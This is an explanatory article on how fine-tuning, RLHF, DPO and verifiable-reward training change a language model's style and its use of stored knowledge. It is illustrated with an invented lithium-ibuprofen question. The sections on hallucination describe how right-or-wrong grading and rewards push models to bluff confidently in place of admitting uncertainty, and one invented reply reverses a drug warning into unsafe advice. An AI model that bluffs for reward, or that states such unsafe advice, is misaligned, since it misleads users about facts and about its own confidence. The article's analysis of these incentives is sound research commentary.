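# How fine-tuning and human feedback change a language model's style and its use of knowledge

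## From text predictor to assistant

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Companies turn such networks into assistants like ChatGPT and Claude in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and picks up grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. The result is called a base model. During post-training, which covers all later training, developers train the base model on example answers, people's judgements of answers and automatic checks until it behaves as an assistant.

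Post-training clearly changes how a model writes. It is harder to tell whether it also changes what the model knows, partly because researchers use "know" in several senses. The question "Can I take ibuprofen while I'm on lithium?" will serve as an example at each stage of training. The question and all the replies to it below are invented. Lithium treats bipolar disorder. Ibuprofen can make the kidneys remove it more slowly, so that it builds up in the blood, sometimes to a toxic level.

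### Predicting text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The data at this stage comes from whoever wrote the text, and nobody labels it.

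A base model therefore continues whatever text it is given. Given the lithium question, it may well continue with "Can I drink alcohol on lithium? Does lithium cause weight gain?", since many web pages list one question after another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he still updates, includes a real example. He prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, also named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

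### Example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the base model prompts together with good answers and trains it to reproduce the answers. The quantity it minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the example answer to it, which is $T$ tokens long. The answer's $t$-th token is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $D$ is the collection of prompt-answer pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the next token of the example answer. The loss falls as these probabilities rise.

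As Lambert points out, fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, except that developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users type. They also wrap each message in special markers that show who is speaking, and the model learns to answer when it reaches the marker for its own turn. The loss treats tokens that convey facts and tokens that convey tone alike, so "toxic" and "sorry" would count the same in an example answer about lithium.

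People wrote the early examples by hand. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts, some from customers of OpenAI's programming interface and some from the contractors. Two years later, other models were writing most of the examples. Lambert reports that the SFT set for Tülu 3 held about a million examples, drawn mainly from systems such as GPT-4o.

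After SFT, the lithium question gets a reply: "Avoid it. Ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in your blood until it becomes toxic."

### Comparisons between answers

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, and preference data takes advantage of this. The contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yields one comparison for every pair of answers, so ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

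A reward model condenses these comparisons into a score. Developers usually take the SFT model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. To train it they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired comparisons, on which the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. The pairwise loss follows from that:

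$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The prompt is again $x$, and the rater preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. $D$ is now the collection of comparisons, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with weights $\phi$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression inside the logarithm is the predicted probability that the rater would choose $y_w$. If the two scores are equal, this probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, so a score has no meaning by itself and does not measure truth.

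The comparison also does not record why the rater chose a reply. Suppose a rater sees the SFT reply about lithium next to this one: "Good that you checked before mixing the two. It's best to avoid ibuprofen, because it can raise the level of lithium in your blood until it becomes toxic." Both replies make the same claims, so a rater who picks the second is expressing a preference for its tone. If one reply had been wrong and the rater had noticed, the choice would have carried information about pharmacology, but it would have been recorded in the same way.

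Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes its own answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Its aim is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

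where $D$ is the set of prompts, $y$ is an answer that the model in training has just written, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model as it stood before this stage. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging that price. A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

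If raters tend to choose courteous replies, an RLHF model will answer the lithium question courteously. This is a change of style, which here means anything about an answer that can change while its factual claims stay the same, such as tone, length, layout or politeness. Lambert uses "style" more narrowly, for manner, and uses "format" for lists, headings and the like. A change in length is usually not a change of style alone, because longer answers usually make more claims.

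Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same comparisons but needs no separate reward model. They started from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution. For a given reward $r$, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. One can turn this around and write the reward in terms of the model:

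$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, the rescaling factor, which would require a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

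Here $\Delta_w$ is the log-probability of the preferred answer under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected answer. The other symbols are defined as before. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs where $\Delta_l$ is currently larger than $\Delta_w$. Unlike in RLHF, the model doesn't generate new answers during training.

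### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the rater. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the method. The model attempts a problem and earns a reward only if a check confirms that its answer is correct. The problems came from existing collections of school and competition mathematics, together with instructions whose constraints software can test. About 10,000 prompts were enough. The lithium example has no such check as an open question, but it does as a multiple-choice question, where the model is rewarded for picking the right option and not for courtesy.

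This stage has grown quickly. For DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in 2025, it took about 147,000 GPU-hours, which Lambert puts at roughly 5% of the total, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the base model. In 2026, single research experiments on the method can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The order of the stages has also become less fixed. Several developers now train a set of specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them all (Kimi K3 has nine such specialists). As a result, outsiders can seldom trace a trait of a commercial assistant to a single stage. Tülu 3 is unusually useful to researchers because Lambert and colleagues released the model after each stage.

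### What "the model knows" can mean

*Defining Knowledge* (2024) argues that researchers have used the word "knowledge" rather loosely about language models. A popular test asks a model to fill the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Models often fill the gap correctly in one wording but wrongly in another with the same meaning, which makes it unclear what knowledge they have. The word can refer to at least four things: whether a model stores a fact, whether it can access the fact, whether it states the fact, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

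A fact is stored when the model's weights encode it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes this from memorising a sentence, since a stored fact is information separate from its original wording. Researchers can't read facts directly off the weights, so they infer storage from the model's behaviour. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question placed at the end of the passage. They included the question because an assistant trained to answer may not continue a passage as expected even when it has encoded the fact. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers were right on either task.

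Access is how reliably a model produces a stored fact when a question calls for it. A model might complete a leaflet on lithium perfectly and still miss the question "Which common painkiller raises lithium levels?" Calderon and colleagues tested access by removing the source passage and asking four questions about each fact, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. A model had to pass all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed this test on 25–33% when they had to answer without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Some of that shortfall reflects how strict the test is. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a looser test, counting a fact as accessible if the model answers any one of many variants of the question correctly, including 30 paraphrases. Access is best treated as a matter of degree between these two extremes.

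A language model can store much more knowledge than it uses in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in three small open models from 2023 and 2024. For each of about 1,700 questions, they collected up to 1,000 different answers and calculated how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. They compared rankings based on the model's own output probabilities with rankings from a simple classifier trained on its internal activity. The classifier did better by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses when writing an answer, so these results are evidence that the models store the knowledge but don't show that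 better prompting would bring it out.

Statement is whether the fact appears in the answer the user gets. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Training can also keep a true fact out of an answer. An assistant may answer the lithium question with only "Please ask your pharmacist", yet give the right reply when the user insists on a yes or a no. The failure there is in statement, since the model can access the fact. This difference is hard to observe from outside, so Ouyang and colleagues measured whether the model's output was true instead of whether it was honest. Measuring honesty would have meant comparing the output with the model's "belief", which they saw no way to infer.

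Finally, a model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model may express confidence in words ("definitely", "I'm not sure"), or researchers may compute it. For example, one of the measures Gekhman and colleagues used is the probability that the model outputs "True" when a prompt asks whether a given answer is correct. A model can give a correct warning about lithium and still be badly calibrated if it states its mistakes about other drugs just as confidently. Very small changes in the prompt also affect how much doubt a model expresses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* therefore labels its questions under two schemes, one of which includes an instruction that invites the reply "I don't know".

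### How style and knowledge get mistaken for each other

Suppose an examiner asks the base model the lithium question and fails it because it replies with two more questions. After SFT, the model warns of toxicity and passes. SFT could have taught it this fact, if one of the example answers covered lithium and painkillers, but the base model may already have had the fact and lacked only the habit of answering. To find out, one could give the base model a lithium leaflet cut off at the sentence on painkillers and see whether its continuation names ibuprofen. Similarly, a reader may think the courteous reply is better informed than the blunt one, although it contains no extra information.

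Now suppose that a further round of training produces this: "Good that you checked before mixing the two. A few days of ibuprofen is usually fine, and your doctor can keep an eye on your lithium level." The opening, length and manner are the same, but a different claim has replaced the warning. Someone skimming the two versions would probably say only that the model had become a little more relaxed. The change in what the model states does not prove that its weights have lost the fact, because it might still complete the leaflet correctly.

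### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim about what fine-tuning changes comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a base model on just 1,000 examples. Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining," whereas "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users." Alignment here means post-training. It follows, the paper argues, that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

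The hypothesis is clear that the facts are stored during pretraining, but much less clear about access to them. Suppose a base model produces the lithium warning for two out of ten wordings of the question, and for nine out of ten after post-training. This could be called a new capability, which would count against the hypothesis. It could also be said that the model has only learned the format for bringing out what it already had, and Zhou and colleagues write elsewhere of learning a style or format "to expose the knowledge" from pretraining. The hypothesis is similarly ambiguous about statement, since it is debatable whether leaving out a warning is a matter of format. It does not address calibration. Using the word "probably" is a matter of format, but putting it in front of the answers that are in fact doubtful requires information about the model's own reliability, and the hypothesis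 does not explain where that information comes from.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" are undefined, which has let supporters and critics argue about different things. They offer a formal version of the hypothesis based on the length of computer programs. Lambert objects on more practical grounds. He agrees that the base model determines most of what a finished model can do and that a few thousand examples can greatly alter its behaviour. But he calls the hypothesis wrong, pointing to base models that learn long chains of reasoning from reinforcement learning on mathematics and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. His own milder view is that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has, but he expects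 even this to hold only where the post-training is light. When Zhou and colleagues wrote, RLVR did not yet have a name, and they had in mind post-training on example answers and human feedback.

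## What each training signal can convey in theory

Calculation alone can test part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Post-training uses a score for an answer, a choice between two answers, or a written answer as its training signal. Each signal holds a limited amount of information. For scores, it is also possible to calculate the best result that training could achieve.

### Rewarding the answers to one question

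Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt $x$, both parts of the objective are averages over the model's answers, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution over answers,

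$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same rescaling factor as in DPO. Solving this for $r(x,y)$ and substituting the result into the objective removes the reference model and leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$ itself.

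*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that RLVR has the same objective and differs only in where the reward comes from, so the solution covers both methods. It also treats the solution as a kind of Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. The update multiplies the ratio of any two answers' probabilities by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the ratio does not change.

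Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.25 and that, on some factual question, the reference model gives the correct answer 10% of the time, a confident wrong answer 60% of the time and "I don't know" 30% of the time. A reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by $e^4$, or about 54.6, while a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. If only the correct answer earns the reward, the three weights become 5.46, 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing by their sum gives the second row of this table:

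| | Correct | Confident but wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Reward for the correct answer only | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Reward for either confident answer | 14% | 85% | 0.8% |

Because of the penalty, the optimal model gives the correct answer only 86% of the time. A model that always gave it would get a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.58, for a net score of 0.42, compared with 0.46 at the optimum.

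The last row describes a rater who likes confident answers but cannot tell which are correct. Training still makes correct answers more common, so a test that counted only those would show a small improvement. But one confident answer in seven is correct both before and after training. The training has provided no information about which answer is true, and answers that admit ignorance have almost disappeared.

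Raters who notice some errors do better than this, but the wrong answer starts out six times as likely as the correct one. The two become equally likely only when the wrong answer scores about 0.45 lower on average. If the gap is smaller, the model will still be wrong more often than right, even though its raters prefer the correct answer.

Rewarding a rare answer raises its probability very little. If the reference model gives the correct answer once in a million attempts, rewarding only that answer raises it to about one in 18,000. If the probability was zero, no reward can raise it. In principle, weakening the penalty to a $\beta$ of about 0.072 would raise the one-in-a-million answer to roughly 50%. In practice, the training algorithm can reward only answers that the model writes, and this answer has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts. Some of the facts that Gekhman and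 colleagues studied were in roughly this position, in that the model apparently stored them but never stated them.

### Where the formula stops applying

Real training does not reach this optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard RLHF algorithm, as one approximate way to pursue the objective. GRPO, a common choice for RLVR, is another. These algorithms maximise substitutes for the objective, so a trained model's probabilities will differ from those in the table.

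Developers can also use the trained model as the reference for a second round, in which case the factor of 54.6 applies again. Three rounds at the optimum would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to 14%, provided that the model wrote it at least once during training.

The formula's biggest simplification is to treat every prompt separately, when a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Rewarding correct answers about lithium might therefore make a model better at recalling facts about other drugs, or might just as easily make it more likely to guess about them. The formula predicts neither effect, though in some experiments models did get better at recalling facts they hadn't been trained on.

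Practice on other questions may improve a model's access to facts it has stored. This matters most for facts the model hardly ever states, because training cannot directly reward an answer that never appears. Better access will not help if the model has not stored the fact and cannot infer it from anything else.

### Counting bits

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. A set of 50,000 choices therefore carries at most 50,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes, the size of roughly a thousand words of plain text.

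A choice between two answers conveys less than one bit when it is partly predictable. If a reward model can already predict the choice with 88% confidence, the choice adds about half a bit on average. Rankings also contain less information than their number of comparisons suggests. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, but together they hold at most 18.5 bits because nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders.

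Only part of the information in raters' choices concerns truth. Suppose one answer in each pair is correct and raters pick it 60% of the time. Each choice then carries about 0.03 bits about which answer is correct, so 50,000 choices carry less than 200 bytes. The rest of the information reflects the raters' tastes, or noise.

An automatic check makes fewer mistakes, but it still returns only "right" or "wrong" for each attempt. A stranger's birthday is one of 365 dates, so specifying it takes 8.5 bits. A model that guessed dates at random, with no memory of earlier guesses, would need 365 attempts on average to earn a reward, whereas a written correction would supply the date immediately.

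Written answers can carry whole facts because each token is a choice among many thousands. The less the model expected a token, the more information it adds. A token the model thought 99% likely adds about 0.01 bits, and one it thought 0.1% likely adds about 10. The total over an answer is the SFT loss measured in bits. A demonstration warning that ibuprofen is dangerous with lithium could therefore give one model a lot of information and another almost none. This total measures how much information a demonstration offers, not how much of it the model will store.

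The one-bit limit applies only to the rater's choice, not to the text of the two answers. In RLHF this makes little difference, because the model being trained writes the answers during reinforcement learning. It matters more in DPO, where Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public collections of comparisons, whose answers may come from other models. If the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, they first train the reference model to reproduce the preferred ones. This step is effectively SFT and can convey facts in the same way.

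A reward model's scores can also contain information that its raters did not provide. The reward model usually starts out as a copy of the SFT model, so it may favour correct answers partly because of knowledge from pretraining. The language model already has this knowledge, but the reward may still help the model use it in its answers.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives a general version of this kind of count. It measures learning by mutual information, the number of bits by which an agent's history of actions and observations reduces uncertainty about its environment. For instance, if a designer knows that the environment is one of $K$ arcade games, the agent can learn at most $\log_2 K$ bits about which one it is. Applying the theory to fine-tuning requires deciding what the "environment" is. The natural candidates are the raters' preferences for RLHF and the answer key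 for RLVR.

Even one bit can have a large effect, such as switching a model from English to French or from one stored claim to its opposite. In principle, 50,000 bits could specify nearly 5,900 birthdays, but the raters would have to know them all and the right dates would have to appear among the answers. So the bit count alone doesn't rule out learning facts from preferences. But it does mean that if a few kilobytes of choices turn a text predictor into a competent assistant, the model already had nearly all of that competence.

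### How little a model needs to perform a task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues turned this idea into something they could measure. In their framework, a task consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function. The complexity of task $T$ at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$. The version that matters here gives the program free use of a model with weights $\theta$:

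$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $P$ is a program, $\text{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, and $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the model. Without a model, a program that solves mathematical word problems would need to include everything the task requires, even how to read English. According to this formal version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, a short program is enough for many such tasks when it has access to a pretrained model.

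The researchers looked for short programs in three ways. Some programs contained a prompt with a few worked examples. Others contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before the test. The rest contained the weights of an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model. The researchers compressed any text with the model itself, and they counted the Python script and its data toward a program's length, but not the standard software libraries. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones, and adapters for the longest.

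The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, all with public weights and training data. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The script alone takes up roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits of each program, depending on the approach, so the task-specific part is even smaller. This seems too little information to teach a model arithmetic or French.

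Higher scores required much larger programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, so the last six points took more than 270 times as many bits as everything before them. Even the largest programs hardly improved on that score. On IFEval, which tests instructions that software can verify (such as writing only in lower case), the best scores required a little over a megabyte.

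Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. With the pretrained Olmo3-7B, the best result required a program of 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. With the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. They describe this as a collapse in complexity, and take it as a precise sense in which post-training makes what the model learned in pretraining easier to access.

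However, the calculation takes the post-trained weights as given, although producing them took about 45 billion tokens of data for the Olmo3 family. The post-trained model needs little further help, but this does not mean that its post-training contained little information. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training. No program tested got the pretrained model that far, including one about the size of the model itself, so post-training may have added something to SmolLM3 besides easier access to what it had already learned.

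They also note that both models' post-training mix included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the collapse. To separate the two effects, they ran the comparison on translation and e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Every length is also an upper bound, because no procedure can find the shortest program in general. This doesn't affect the claim that a few hundred bytes are enough, but it weakens the comparison before and after post-training, since the pretrained model might also have had a short program that nobody found. The lengths don't include the data and computation used in the search. An adapter may be small even though finding it took a training set of 395,000 problems.

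Raghavendra and colleagues objected to the original hypothesis because scores keep rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a task may need far more information at a higher level of performance, which is why their definition includes $\delta$. This is a fair reply, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They decline to say how short a program must be, or how good its score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. Their results strongly support the hypothesis for a reader who thinks 72% is a high score on GSM8K, but much less for one who cares about the last ten points.

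None of the three tasks in the main results tests factual recall, and there is good reason to expect recall to behave differently. A short prompt can bring out a general skill that the model already has, and it may also bring out stored facts by showing the model what sort of answer to give. But facts missing from the model have to be added to the program one at a time, and they cannot be compressed if they follow no pattern. A thousand missing birthdays would take about 8,500 bits and two thousand would take twice that, so the growth in program length would indicate how many facts were missing.

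### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on facts without a pattern. The mostly theoretical paper, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and argues that pretraining would produce them even from error-free text.

Their proof rests on a link between writing and judging. Any language model can also serve as a classifier of statements, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. If no classifier could tell true birthdays from false ones, then a model that writes birthdays must often write false ones. For arbitrary facts they derive a bound which, leaving out terms that shrink with more data and more possible wrong answers, is

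$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \delta_{\text{cal}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and $\delta_{\text{cal}}$ measures one kind of miscalibration, which the pretraining loss pushes towards zero. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

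Post-training could in principle eliminate errors of this sort. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could look up answers to a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for sums and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make none of these errors, but it would no longer match the probabilities of its training text. They argue that assistants rarely abstain because of how people grade them.

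Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero, even at 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a model judge with a ten-point scale, but even there "I don't know" may score below an answer that contains invented details. A model that never guesses when unsure will rank below an otherwise identical one that always does, so a developer who wants to top the leaderboards has a reason to train the second.

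In RLVR the same arithmetic applies directly to training, because the usual reward is also 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The earlier table, in which this reward raised the correct answer to 86% and left wrong answers still twice as common as abstentions, assumes that training can single out the correct answer to that question. If the model instead cannot tell which of its confident answers are right, training can change only how often it answers. As before, it starts by answering 70% of such questions and gets one in seven of those right, so answering earns 1/7 of a point on average. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the optimum raises the share of questions it answers to about 81%, and six out of seven of those answers are still wrong. A reward for correctness can thus improve access to knowledge on some questions and encourage bluffing on others.

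The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The model is to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Under the 75% rule, the model that is right one time in seven would lose about 2.4 points per answer and should abstain. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt such rules, since a separate hallucination test would carry little weight against so many that reward guessing. Stating the threshold also means that a single model can be the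 best at every threshold, by adjusting how often it answers.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) replies that the argument includes two causes of hallucination without separating them in an experiment. A model may invent an answer because it cannot retrieve the fact, or because training has rewarded it for answering instead of abstaining. The paper compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at retrieving an answer in both cases, but the honest response is different.

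Changing the reward gives more direct evidence on incentives. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an open expression of uncertainty. In the worked example above, this reward would bring "I don't know" to 73%, the correct answer to 24% and the wrong one to 3%. The real model moved in the same direction. It had rarely abstained before training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% because it had become better at choosing when to answer, though it gave slightly fewer correct answers overall. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for abstaining could cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance,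 particularly in larger models.

Getting a model to follow a stated confidence threshold is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method, which put the target in the prompt, failed to make models behave differently at different targets. It proposes a new training method that it says does teach models to adjust. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but objects on commercial grounds that the user experience would suffer. If so, raters may well mark down an honest "I don't know" too, and preference training would then push models towards guessing even if every benchmark changed its rules.

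## Comparing the same model before and after post-training

Many developers of open models release both the base model and the assistant they built from it, so researchers can give the two models the same text and see where they differ. In the first comparisons, from 2023, researchers looked at what the models wrote. More recently, they have looked at the models' internal activity.

### Counting the tokens that change

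Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and post-trained models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* to get direct evidence on the superficial alignment hypothesis. They had a post-trained model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the post-trained model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

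Across 1,000 instructions, 77.7% of the tokens chosen by the chat version of Llama-2-7b were the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Meta had trained the chat version with both SFT and RLHF. Two pairs of models that differed only by SFT gave similar results. Lin and colleagues reported that 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three for all three pairs, although the 92.2% figure would mean nearly 8% for the Llama-2 pair.

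Many of the shifted tokens concerned manner. "Thank" and "Hello" open an answer politely, "Here" and "1" introduce a list, "However" and "sorry" lead into warnings or refusals, and "Remember" begins a closing reminder. Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choice matched the post-trained model's for "Chihuahua" and for most of the details of its weight and length. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the answer itself. Shifts were most common at the start of an answer. After about the first five tokens, the post-trained model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

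This is good evidence that base models can access many of the facts in an assistant's answers. It does not show that the two models would give similar answers, because the base model was always continuing text that the post-trained model had begun. Given only the lithium question, a base model might continue with two more questions. Given the question and "Avoid it. Ibuprofen can raise", it might rank nearly every remaining token of the assistant's answer first. The count therefore measures how much steering the base model needs, and a single shifted token near the start can determine the rest of the answer.

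The method also gives every token the same weight. Suppose a base model would write "ibuprofen is not safe with lithium", and post-training changes this to "ibuprofen is safe with lithium" in an answer of 100 tokens. If "safe" was the base model's second choice after "is", the method would record one marginal position and 99 unshifted ones, even though the advice has reversed. Lin and colleagues list "cannot" among the tokens that shift often, and although it usually begins a refusal, it can also reverse a claim.

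Nor do ranks reveal much about confidence. A token counts as unshifted whether post-training leaves its probability at 40% or raises it to 99%.

### A prompt in place of post-training

If post-training mostly changes a model's style, a prompt that demonstrates that style should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens for base models. It describes a helpful, honest and polite assistant, then gives three questions with example answers. They wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, restating the question in an engaging way, using a numbered list where it suited and ending with a short summary.

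GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality. ChatGPT graded the answers to another 200 instructions for safety. The table gives the average over all six qualities, with the factuality score in brackets.

| Base model | Simple prompt, no examples | URIAL prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 (3.14) | 4.33 (4.16) | 4.47 (4.26) |
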